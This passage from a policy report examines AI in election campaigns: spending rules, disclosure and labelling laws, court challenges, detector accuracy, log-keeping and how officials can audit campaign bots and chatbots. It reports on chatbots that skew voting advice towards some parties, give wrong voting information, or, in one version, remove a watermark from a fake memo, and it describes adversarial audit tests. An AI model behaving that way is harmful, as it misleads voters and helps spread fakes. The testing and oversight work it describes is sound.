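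The one very large figure comes from outside the reports. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. By 11 October 2026, campaigns and their allies had spent more than $137 million on 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI. The group detected less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88 per cent of the $137 million.

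Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how researchers identified advertisements that used AI by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and looking for AI-made images. They took the spending on each advertisement from estimates by the tracking firm AdImpact. The project considers its $137 million total an undercount, because many uses of AI leave no visible trace. The total covers what sponsors paid to show the advertisements on television, streaming services and websites. This averaged $600,000 per advertisement, though a clip may have cost only a few hundred dollars to generate. The total therefore reflects how widely sponsors showed AI-made material, but gives almost no indication of what AI cost them.

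### Four times the calls for the same money

The California congressional campaign whose two engineers built their own software made 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call, according to Higher Ground Labs. The company invests in campaign technology and was promoting what such tools can do. It did not give the cost in dollars, explain how it calculated the comparison, or say that AI made the calls. Much of the saving may have come from not paying a vendor for dialling software, and the figure may leave out the engineers' pay.

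Even so, suppose the figure is right and a call usually costs 20 cents. The campaign's 1.5 million calls would normally have cost $300,000, but it paid $75,000. For $300,000 it could have made 6 million calls. Congressional candidates have no spending limit, so the saving broke no rule in this case. But anyone who used the usual price to estimate the number of calls from the campaign's spending would have counted only a quarter of them.

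In Britain, the same saving would weaken the spending limit. A parliamentary candidate could spend roughly £20,000 in the final weeks of the 2024 campaign. At 20p a call, £5,000 of that would pay for 25,000 calls, enough to reach about a third of the voters in a typical constituency. At 5p a call, it would pay for 100,000, more than one for every voter. The national limit for a party contesting every seat also rose in 2023, from about £19 million to £35 million, largely to make up for two decades of inflation. If calls cost a quarter as much, a party that spent the same share of the limit on them could make more than seven times as many as before. Written evidence on the 2026 bill, published by UK Parliament, argued that whoever sets the limits should weigh inflation against the falling cost of digital campaigning.

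Four times the calls would not bring four times the votes, because people who already ignore campaign texts will ignore more of them. Cheap contact also helps candidates with little money, which is one purpose of spending limits. The limits still restrict much of what parties do. According to the LSE article, unsolicited material, such as leaflets, and advertising made up about 65 per cent of their spending, and AI does not make postage or airtime cheaper. But spending limits have largely stopped limiting reach through calls, texts and online conversations.

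### Better ways to count

The most obvious reform is to add a separate line for AI to the spending return. Vague headings were a problem in Britain before AI. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for changes to the voting system, complained that parties could hide online advertising under "market research" or "unsolicited material". Spotlight on Corruption wants more detailed invoices and would let the Electoral Commission change the headings without an act of Parliament. With that power, the Commission could add a line for AI before the next general election.

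A spending line for AI would show which campaigns report using it, but not how much they use it. The Republican National Committee's entry would be $9,700, a negligible sum for an organisation of its size. Because office software now includes AI, treasurers would also disagree about what to count, and campaigns with honest treasurers would look like the heaviest users. An authority would learn more if campaigns named the vendor and purpose of any system that talks to voters.

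Valuing donated AI at its market price needs little new law, since both countries already value gifts this way, but it does need guidance on which price to use. A sensible starting point is the provider's public price on the day of use for model access, and the vendor's normal fee for a finished product such as a texting bot. The difference can be large, because the model behind a bot may cost a few pounds to run while a vendor charges thousands for the service.

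That difference creates a risk for volunteers. If a student builds a bot for a local candidate at home and an official values it at a vendor's £5,000 fee, the bot uses up a quarter of the candidate's limit. Candidates would start refusing such help. An authority could avoid this by counting only what volunteers pay for computing and model access, while still counting gifts from companies at full market price. Some companies would then ask employees to volunteer in the evenings, as they already can with other kinds of work.

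The third option is for campaigns to report the number of automated messages, calls and conversations in each race, as well as money. Vendors already keep such totals, as the figures from Convos and Vector Political show. The group that texted 1.1 million people in the Wisconsin court election could have reported its numbers in one line. An authority would have to define these terms, for instance by counting a conversation only if the voter replied with something other than a request to stop.

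Activity figures would also help officials check declared spending. A campaign that declared 1.5 million calls and $3,000 of spending on them would have paid a fifth of a cent per call, probably less than the phone charges alone, and officials could ask who paid the rest. Vote Leave's undeclared spending came to light only after journalists and a reopened investigation pursued it. A mismatch like this would give an authority a reason to investigate sooner. A dishonest campaign can understate both figures, but its vendor and the phone carriers hold separate records of the calls.

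The main objection is the burden on small campaigns. Most candidates have no professional treasurer, and the Epping Forest form is already a lot of paperwork for somebody seeking an unpaid seat on a parish council. A threshold of 1,000 automated conversations in one race, the level suggested earlier for a register, would exempt nearly all small campaigns, and vendors could produce the totals for campaigns above it. Electoral authorities would also need staff time to check the extra figures, but Power and Jeong argue in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Political Finance Oversight* that authorities could use AI for routine checks of donation and spending data.

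Activity reports should leave out volunteers' own conversations. Otherwise campaigns would have to log every doorstep chat, and some people would stop volunteering. But a volunteer may also press "send" on text that a model has written, and some campaigns would arrange this to stay under the threshold. Counting every exchange in which software writes the replies, even if a person sends them, would close that gap.

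Activity reporting is also more likely to survive a challenge in American courts than any cap on the number of conversations, because the Supreme Court has accepted disclosure rules far more readily than limits on campaigning. An authority would learn more about AI campaigning from activity reporting than from either of the other two reforms, and a pilot in one set of local elections would show whether vendors' totals are consistent enough to publish.

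## Telling voters that they are dealing with AI

Spending returns and activity reports go to officials, usually after the vote. Voters need some facts sooner, while they are reading a message or deciding whether to answer it. Legislators have created three separate duties to provide them, though people often call all three "disclosure". An imprint names the people behind a message. An AI label marks a picture, recording or text as AI-made. A bot disclosure tells voters that they are talking to a machine.

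A campaign can meet one of these duties and ignore the others. The Wisconsin group that introduced its bot as "a virtual assistant" made a bot disclosure of sorts, but the phrase alone does not reveal who paid. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that "you really can't tell who they're coming from". An imprint, unlike a bot disclosure, would address her complaint.

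### One law for each duty

| Duty | Example of a law | What it covers | What voters must be told | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprint | Britain's Elections Act 2022 | Paid digital political advertisements from anyone, and unpaid election material from parties, candidates and registered campaigners | Name and address of the promoter and of anyone the promoter acts for | All year |
| AI label | Wisconsin's 2024 law on synthetic media | Campaign audio and video with AI-generated content | "Contains content generated by AI" | All year |
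| Bot disclosure | California's 2018 bot law | Bots that communicate online with Californians to influence a vote or a sale | That it is a bot, clearly and conspicuously, in no set words | All year |

Britain's digital imprint rule took effect in November 2023. The imprint must appear in the material where that is practical. Otherwise, voters must be able to reach it directly from the material, for example through a link. The rule applies to material that a campaigner makes available to the public or a section of it, which plainly includes a web page that invites voters to chat with a bot but may not include a reply that the bot composes for one voter.

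In Wisconsin, a campaign that omits the required AI label can forfeit up to $1,000 per violation, whether or not the content misled anyone. But the law covers only audio and video, so it did not apply to the text conversations in the state's court election.

California's bot law is weaker than its reputation suggests. As enacted, it forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so influence their vote. Disclosing the bot protects a campaign from liability under the law, but a campaign that hid the bot and made only accurate statements could argue that it deceived nobody about the content. The law also defines "online" in terms of public websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary text messages.

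According to Javaid, campaigns in California and North Dakota have a stricter duty to tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. The text of California's 2018 law does not require disclosure in the first message, but a campaign that follows the stricter version will comply with both versions. In July 2026 New Jersey was considering a rule that would make campaigns disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election-related information, which could cover a bot that only explains how to vote.

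From August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that users learn they are dealing with AI during the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious. The duty applies regardless of intent and is not limited to elections, so it would cover a party's persuasion system as well as ChatGPT.

### When a bot should identify itself

A rule requiring disclosure in the first message is hard to apply because the bot usually takes over only after the voter answers a person's text. If the rule applies to the opening text, a campaign can say that no bot was involved yet. If it applies to the bot's first reply, the voter learns about the bot only after replying. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring campaigns to disclose in the opening text that software will write the replies.

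One notice may not be enough, because a voter can write to the same number weeks later, having forgotten or deleted the first message. The bot should identify itself again after a long gap and whenever someone asks whether they are talking to a person. "Virtual assistant" is a poor label for the bot, since some human assistants who work remotely use the same title.

Josh Justice, the chief executive of Peerly, a texting company that relies on human senders, told Javaid that a disclaimer makes AI texting "a lot better" but defeats the purpose of personal outreach. He has a reason to say so, since he competes with the AI vendors. Experiments so far haven't settled whether disclosure makes a bot less persuasive, but voters have a good reason to want it either way. Campaigns keep what people tell these bots, and voters who know that a machine is recording the conversation can decide how much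 to reveal.

### What the American state laws cover

Federal law requires no AI label on campaign material. In October 2026 Shontel Brown, a Democratic member of Congress, proposed requiring one on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates. The states have moved faster, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) lists laws that 26 of them enacted from 2019 to 2025. Deseret News counted 29 states, probably because it included later laws.

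Of the 26 states with laws on AI content in campaigns, Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content and the other 24 require a label. At least 16 of the laws explicitly cover only deceptive material. Oregon's, for instance, covers material that would give a reasonable person a materially different impression than the original recording would. Nine laws, including Wisconsin's, apply more broadly.

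The period a law covers matters as much as its definition. Ten laws apply all year, and the other 16 apply only around an election, most often for the 90 days before it. The Texas law covers 30 days before an election, and California's covers 120 days before and 60 after. Penalties range from none in Nevada and the Dakotas to five years in prison for repeat offenders in Minnesota. Several states leave enforcement to the candidate, who can sue for damages. Colorado requires deepfakes to carry metadata (information stored inside the file) that identifies the tool that made them and the date and time. An investigator could use this metadata even after someone has cropped out the visible label.

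Minnesota's election deepfake law, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), shows how many conditions an authority may have to prove. A person commits an offence by spreading a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person must have known, or reasonably should have known, that it was a deepfake, and the deepfake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. A candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

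Minnesota's definition also includes "any technological representation of speech or conduct", which might cover a rival's texting bot that posed convincingly as a candidate. It would not cover a campaign's own bot, because the candidate has consented.

### What 12,977 campaigns disclosed

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, of the University of Washington, also measured what campaigns do. They listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor from 2023 to 2025, and found 8,171 campaign websites and 4,246 X accounts. They added 2,076 campaign emails from an archive. They used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to assess the text and GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to assess the images.

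The detectors flagged 7.6 per cent of 29,996 text samples and 6.1 per cent of 104,562 images as AI-made. Among the text samples, the share was highest in X posts (8.2 per cent) and lowest in emails (3.7 per cent). AI content rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House, although the House figure for 2025 is based on 12 candidates in special elections. Incumbents' campaigns scored about 20 per cent lower than challengers' on the study's measure of AI content.

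Hardly anyone disclosed using AI-made content. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 505 X posts with images that the model had flagged, and found no label from the candidate or the platform. A search of all the website text found one disclosure, on a site whose owner said it contained AI-made content but did not say which parts.

Campaign spending reports added little information. In the states and federal races with searchable reports, 129 candidates in the sample declared spending on AI tools, mostly for outreach and office work. The detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Only four had paid for a tool that makes images or other graphics. The other flagged images presumably came from free tools, consultants or software that campaigns already had, unless the detector was wrong about them.

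Candidates in states with AI election laws did not use measurably less AI overall. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect with candidates elsewhere in the same years. Federal candidates under a state law used slightly less AI content, but there was no difference among state or municipal candidates. In a simpler model without the before-and-after comparison, candidates used 6 per cent more AI content under labelling laws and 15 per cent more under prohibitions. The researchers warn that none of this shows that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

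The study's finding of no effect is unsurprising, because the laws did not cover most of this content. An AI-drafted page about a candidate's tax policy or an AI-generated sunrise behind a slogan does not falsely show anyone saying or doing anything. Most of the laws apply only to "materially deceptive" material, and many apply only in the last three months before an election. The researchers did not assess which images were deceptive. They also treated a state's law as covering website text all year, because they could not tell when a campaign had posted it.

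Therefore, not all of the 505 unlabelled posts are breaches, and possibly none are. To find any, an official would have to pick out the images that realistically show a real person in an invented scene, then check each post's date and state. The study does show that voters learn little about ordinary AI use from these laws. Campaigns have no reason to disclose such use voluntarily, since voters think worse of campaigns that use AI.

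### Why a detector's flag proves little

The detector's errors are a further reason for caution. The Washington team tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images, half of them AI-made, from an earlier study of election pictures on X. The model disagreed with the earlier labels on 21.7 per cent of the images. Missed AI images made up 16.5 per cent of the whole set, and false alarms 5.2 per cent.

Those figures are less reassuring when divided by the right totals. The missed images come to about 56 of the 170 AI images, or a third, and the false alarms to about 18 of the 170 real ones, or a tenth.

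AI images are much rarer among campaign images than in that test. If 6 per cent of 1,000 campaign images were AI-made, the detector would catch about 40 of those 60, but it would also flag about 98 of the 940 real images. Only 40 of its 138 flags, or 29 per cent, would be right. If an authority wrote to the campaign behind every flagged image, about seven in ten of its accusations would be wrong.

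The real figure is probably better than that. The detector flagged only 6.1 per cent of the campaign images, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of real images than the tenth it flagged in the test. Some of its apparent errors in the test may also have been labelling mistakes in the earlier study. If the false-alarm rate were 3 per cent and the detector still caught two thirds of AI images, about half of the flags would be right. Nobody knows the actual false-alarm rate, because the researchers did not check the flagged campaign images against the originals.

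This also affects the 505 posts. If only 29 per cent of those images were AI-made, there would still be about 150 AI images without a label, so even a poor detector is enough to conclude that campaigns rarely label AI images, though not to accuse a particular candidate.

Authorities can get more reliable flags from the same tool by using it only on images that draw complaints. If half of 1,000 such images were AI-made, the detector would correctly flag about 335 of them and wrongly flag about 52 real ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be right. Even then, the sensible next step is to ask the campaign for the original photograph or file and to treat its answer as the evidence.

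Detectors are almost useless for finding undisclosed bots. Gueorguieva and colleagues had to discard text samples shorter than 70 tokens, roughly 50 words, because the detector Pangram cannot judge them, and many text messages are shorter than that.

### What the courts have struck down

Several laws on AI content have been challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Many of the cases began with a parody campaign video that Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, published in July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California enacted two of these laws that September.

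California's AB 2839 let any recipient of "materially deceptive" election content sue the person who distributed it. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state also had to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and he ruled that it had not.

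Mendez objected that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that could harm a candidate but not those that flattered one. He also objected that it let almost anyone sue, including people the content had not hurt. He considered its test of whether content was "reasonably likely" to damage a candidate's prospects too vague, and the state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law. A satirist could escape liability by adding a notice, but Mendez wrote that a compulsory notice on a parody "would kill the joke", and in many videos the required text would have filled the screen.

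Mendez's order protects only the named plaintiffs, so AB 2839 remains law for everyone else, though California would struggle to enforce it. Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which would have made large platforms block deceptive election content, because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what users post. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, California asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. The challengers replied in March. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by Kohls's lawyers, lists no decision.

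Other states have also lost in court. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on deceptive media (The Washington Times, 2026). In Montana, former state senator Dan Bartel sent out mailers with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). The state's election regulator received three complaints. On the eve of the court hearing in August, he concluded that the mailers were satire and announced that he would dismiss all three complaints, according to Bartel's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, 2026). The judge ruled on the law anyway and found in September that it violated the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates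 First Amendment*).

Minnesota's prohibition is still in force, but no court has upheld it. Kohls challenged it with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit appeals court held that Kohls could not sue, because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. It held that Franson, who had voted for the law, could sue, but refused to suspend it because she had waited 16 months to go to court. The court did not rule on whether the law violates free speech.

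X also challenged the Minnesota law. In July 2025 the court put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal was over and let its Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December a judge dismissed the Section 230 claim for lack of standing because X had not shown that it spreads deepfakes with the intent to influence elections (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). The appeals court has since refused to rehear Kohls's case, which Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) describes as on hold for possible coordination with X's. Minnesota can enforce the law in the meantime.

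### Which duties are likely to survive

The imprint is legally the safest of the three in the United States. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on paid political broadcasts by eight votes to one, even as it freed companies to spend on elections. Its 1995 ruling protecting anonymous leaflets limits imprint rules for individuals who act alone, but has little effect on rules for candidates, committees and the vendors they hire.

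A rule requiring bots to disclose themselves has a good chance of surviving in court, because an official can apply it without deciding whether a statement is true, whether a picture looks real or which candidate it hurts. The California law failed because it required those judgements. The best precedent is a footnote in *Riley* (1988). The Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached charity, but added that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. Requiring a bot to tell voters "I am an automated program" is similar.

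Mendez would probably be less sympathetic, because he thinks even a pure transparency rule must pass the strictest test if it compels noncommercial speech. No appeals court appears to have decided this question for campaign bots. A state would improve its odds in court by keeping the notice short and applying it only to campaigns and groups above a threshold of activity.

AI labelling requirements are more vulnerable in court, and how vulnerable depends largely on whom they cover. A requirement that candidates and committees label their own advertisements resembles the disclaimers that courts already accept. California has such a rule, and it stayed in force when Judge Mendez blocked AB 2839 (Los Angeles Times, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024). A requirement that covers every citizen who posts a joke is likely to fail. A law can also cover too little,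 and Mendez faulted parts of AB 2839 for singling out satirists and candidates while leaving more harmful content unlabelled.

Outright prohibitions do worst, except for bans on demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Mendez suggested that California could target those statements instead. Such a ban would cover a bot that gives voters the wrong polling day, an error that no label would correct.

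These limits are specific to the United States. British and EU legislators have more room to require labels, and Brazil already requires them. But AI content is just as hard to detect in other countries, so a labelling rule that relies on officials to spot it will catch few of the campaigns that ignore the rule. A rule that bots must disclose that they are bots is easier to check, because an official can text a campaign's number and read the reply.

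## Finding out what the systems say to voters

An official who texts a campaign's number can check whether the bot identifies itself, but not what it has told other voters. An ad library would not show this either, because nobody publishes the replies that a persuasion system writes for each voter. The other sources of evidence are voters' complaints, logs kept by the campaign or vendor, the provider's data, registers of systems and accounts, and audit tests in which testers pose as voters and record the replies.

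### Complaints and screenshots

Complaints cost almost nothing to collect and can reach an authority within minutes, but voters complain only about what they notice. Someone who gets the wrong polling day from a bot has no reason to doubt it until they find the polling station closed. If a bot broke a rule in 2 per cent of 100,000 conversations and one in every thousand affected voters complained, the authority would hear about two of the 2,000 breaches.

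In the Netherlands, five platforms have agreed to give priority to posts that the interior ministry reports as a risk to the running of an election. The ministry reported two posts around the parliamentary election of October 2025, one to X and one to Meta, according to its letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). Either there was little to report or officials saw little of what voters saw. For the local elections of March 2026, ACM, the Dutch regulator for consumer protection and online platforms, tried to make people more willing to report problems.

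In the clearest case that spring, local journalists reported that AI voting aids, websites that suggest a party to each voter, were listing parties that did not exist and raising subjects that local councils do not control. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), an internal memo, notes that most of the coverage concerned one site, keus.nl. Its maker took it offline, calling it an interesting experiment with too many faults. Voters can see when a recommended party is missing from the ballot, but nobody can tell from a single conversation that an aid recommends one real party too often.

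Screenshots are easy to forge, so before relying on one, officials should look at the message on the voter's phone and compare it with the vendor's log.

### What a usable log contains

A log is an operator's software record of each conversation and the settings behind it. Logs are the only source that can cover every real conversation. But a vague duty to "keep records" would let a campaign hand over transcripts without the instructions that produced them, so the law or the authority has to list what a log must include.

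| Record | What the operator should keep | What an official can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The text that tells the model whom to support and what to avoid, the campaign documents it answers from, and the time of every change | Whether the campaign asked for the breach |
| Model version | Provider, model, version and settings, with the date of each change | Whether a provider's update caused the problem |
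| Messages | Both sides of every conversation in full, with time, language and channel, and any replies that a filter blocked | What the voter read |
| Targeting data | The list the voter came from and any personal details the model received | Whether some groups of voters got different claims |
| Human interventions | Who wrote the opening text, and who approved, edited or stopped a conversation | Which person to question |
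| Retention period | All of the above for three years | What happened, even if a case opens two years later |

If a campaign bot promises to cancel student debt, its messages prove that it made the promise, but only its instructions and documents can show whether the campaign asked for it or the model made it up. The instructions alone would not be enough, because a model can depart from them. keus.nl ran on Claude, and in an answer published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the Dutch government warned that such systems stay unreliable even under very strict instructions.

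Officials also cannot count on recreating a conversation later, so the log has to contain its exact wording. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time a case opens.

The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so they must keep automatic logs, which companies must store for at least six months. Six months is too short for campaign cases, since Britain's Electoral Commission announced its findings on Vote Leave almost 25 months after the referendum. American political committees already have to keep their financial records for three years. Storage is cheap, because 100,000 conversations of 1,000 words each take up about 600 megabytes, but protecting and reading the records costs far more.

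An operator might edit its log of conversations after a complaint. To detect this, the authority can require the operator to send it a hash of each day's log. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single word of the file produces a different hash, but nobody can work out the contents from the hash. If a log that the operator later hands over does not match its hash, somebody has altered it. This check does not reveal conversations that the operator left out before computing the hash.

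### Reading logs without exposing voters

Some people talk to campaign bots for hours, and the logs record what they say about their politics. EU law prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The Dutch data protection authority reminded political parties of this in a March 2024 letter, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A government office that held transcripts of citizens' political conversations would itself be a danger, especially if party appointees ran it. It is safer to leave the logs with the vendor or an independent custodian and let officials see only part of them.

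Officials can limit how many conversations they see by reading only a sample. The authority should draw the sample at random itself, since a vendor would be tempted to pick flattering conversations. Reading 3,000 conversations out of 100,000 would expose 3 per cent of the voters involved and take about 150 hours, at three minutes each.

Redaction software adds further protection by replacing names, phone numbers and addresses with codes, while the vendor keeps the list that links codes to people. Redaction works imperfectly on long conversations, because a voter who mentions her job, her village and her son's illness can be identified without her name. Staff who read the samples therefore need a legal duty of secrecy.

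Access on suspicion protects privacy best, since officials read conversations only when they have a reason to. But it recreates the Electoral Commission's problem of needing evidence before opening a case. An audit test or a random, redacted sample of conversations from every large system can supply that first evidence. Officials would then ask for full transcripts only when the test or sample showed a probable breach, and for a voter's identity only when the case could not proceed without it.

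### What providers and registers can add

A provider can see patterns across many customers, such as one operator running bots for several campaigns. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002 per cent, or five conversations in a sample of that size.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks. The sample came from a fairly quiet week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of American conversations on Election Day concerned elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in that week. Both analyses cover Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. A vendor's texting bot would normally use the developer interface, through which other companies' software sends text to the model and receives its replies, so its conversations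 would not appear in these figures. Anthropic also counted breaches of its own rules, using its own methods. OpenAI bans campaign messaging at scale, but outsiders likewise cannot check from its data how often customers ignore the ban.

Electoral authorities can get published provider data for free, but they usually need a legal order to get anything more. When people run a model they have downloaded, the provider has no record of its use.

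With a register, campaigns supply the information in advance. For the 2025 elections, the Philippine Commission on Elections required candidates, parties and their campaign teams to register their official social media accounts, websites and other online campaign platforms, and to disclose the use of AI in campaign material. The commission had at first planned to require registration of private accounts that supporters set up mainly to campaign, but it dropped that requirement.

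The authority needs a database and some staff to maintain a register. The register misses swarms and contains none of the conversations held through the listed accounts, but officials can use it to identify which accounts and phone numbers to test.

### Tests of public chatbots

Officials can run audit tests without any data from the operator. Testers have already run them on general-purpose chatbots in the Netherlands, the United States and Brazil, where the tests were called Boca de IA.

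The best-known European test came from the Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's AI supervision. A week before the October 2025 election, it published its results for ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat. The testers wrote 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked the chatbots for voting advice (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). They compared the answers with those from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch tools that match a voter's answers to about 30 questions with the parties' positions.

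The chatbots put either Geert Wilders' PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so with equal numbers of profiles for each, an even-handed adviser would have put one of any two given parties first about 13 per cent of the time. The chatbots almost never recommended the Christian Democrats (CDA), which went on to win 18 of the 150 seats, even for profiles that matched the party's views exactly.

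The results of such tests depend on the measure used. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 real German survey respondents. Most would have ended up with a party closer to their views by following its advice. Yet it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. A chatbot can therefore help most of its users and still favour some parties overall. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) also found that chatbots favoured certain Danish parties.

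None of this broke Dutch campaign law. The authority asked providers to stop their chatbots giving voting advice, and the ministry, which had no power to ban or regulate AI voting aids, held talks with Anthropic and OpenAI. The authority repeated its test for the March 2026 local elections.

In the United States, the Brennan Center tested six chatbots on election falsehoods between February and August 2026. The researchers used election deniers' biographies and social media feeds to write queries containing false claims (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). None of the chatbots endorsed the claims, even when pressed, though some made smaller mistakes in rejecting them. Claude, for example, wrote that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

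Every image tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box. When the researchers showed the fakes to the chatbots, most of the chatbots failed to identify them as AI-made, including some that had generated the images.

The third test covered voting logistics, which matter more to an electoral authority because a wrong answer can stop somebody from voting. In October 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14 per cent of answers from seven chatbots were wrong or outdated, as McQue reported for NPR. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive.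 The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web version.

Whether tests run through developer interfaces show what voters see has been disputed since at least early 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* then reported a test in which most of the expert raters judged about half of the AI models' answers inaccurate. The testers had used developer interfaces, and the Las Vegas Sun noted that these do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Meta complained that its model Llama 2 was meant for developers. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) countered that public chatbots on Perplexity Labs and Poe ran on it.

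The objection is sound for voters who open Claude's website, because a test through the developer interface can miss whatever safeguards Anthropic has added there. It is wrong for voters who answer a campaign text, or who used keus.nl. They reach the model through a company's own software, and a test through the developer interface comes closer to that experience. Testers can avoid the argument by asking the same questions through both channels in the same week and publishing the results separately.

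### Running an audit test

Suppose an authority wants to know whether a campaign's texting bot gives voters false information about how to vote. It could proceed as follows.

1. Define the breach in writing before the first conversation. Results depend heavily on this choice. Researchers at Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various subjects to four chatbots in a test described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). About 36 per cent of the answers on elections contained a factual error, but 90 per cent failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. For the texting bot, a workable definition is a false statement about the date, place, method of voting or who may vote, checked against the official rules for that voter's address. The authority must also decide whether omissions count. The States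 United Democracy Center, an American pro-democracy group, found no factual errors in ChatGPT's answers in winter 2026, but ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90 per cent of its questions about races for governor.

2. Choose voter profiles and languages that match the people the system reaches. For general-purpose chatbots, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) shows the scale this can take. The research group put 400 prompts to each of six models, covered ten US states because voting rules differ between them, and looked for gaps between languages.

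3. Ask each question several times, each time in a fresh conversation, and include follow-up questions that push towards a wrong answer. In the 2024 test, the French model Mixtral correctly answered that Californians cannot vote by text, then replied enthusiastically when a tester went on to ask how to do it.

4. Use the channel that voters use, which here means ordinary text messages from ordinary phones. If a system has several modes, test each of them. In the Brennan Center's first round, one version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo, and a faster version of the same product removed it.

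5. Save every exchange in full, with the time, the phone number and a recording of the screen, before the operator knows about the test.

6. Have two people score each conversation separately, without knowing which campaign it came from, and let a third settle disagreements. Software can sort the transcripts, but its errors are a poor basis for an accusation.

7. Send the operator the transcripts and invite a reply before publishing or penalising anything. The operator may be able to show that an answer was right for one county or that a tester misread it. The operator should hear about a wrong voting date at once, before the scoring is finished.

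Officials who pose as voters may need explicit legal permission, because in some countries the law limits undercover work by public bodies.

### How many conversations to test

If 2 per cent of a system's conversations breach a rule, each test has a 98 per cent chance of finding no breach, and *n* independent tests have a 0.98ⁿ chance of finding none. That chance is 5.03 per cent after 148 tests and 4.93 per cent after 149, so 149 is the smallest number of tests that gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach. For any breach rate *p*, the number is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

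| Share of conversations with a breach | Breaches in 100,000 conversations | Chance that 149 tests find none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14,000 | Almost nil | 20 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 5% | 149 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 86% | 2,995 |

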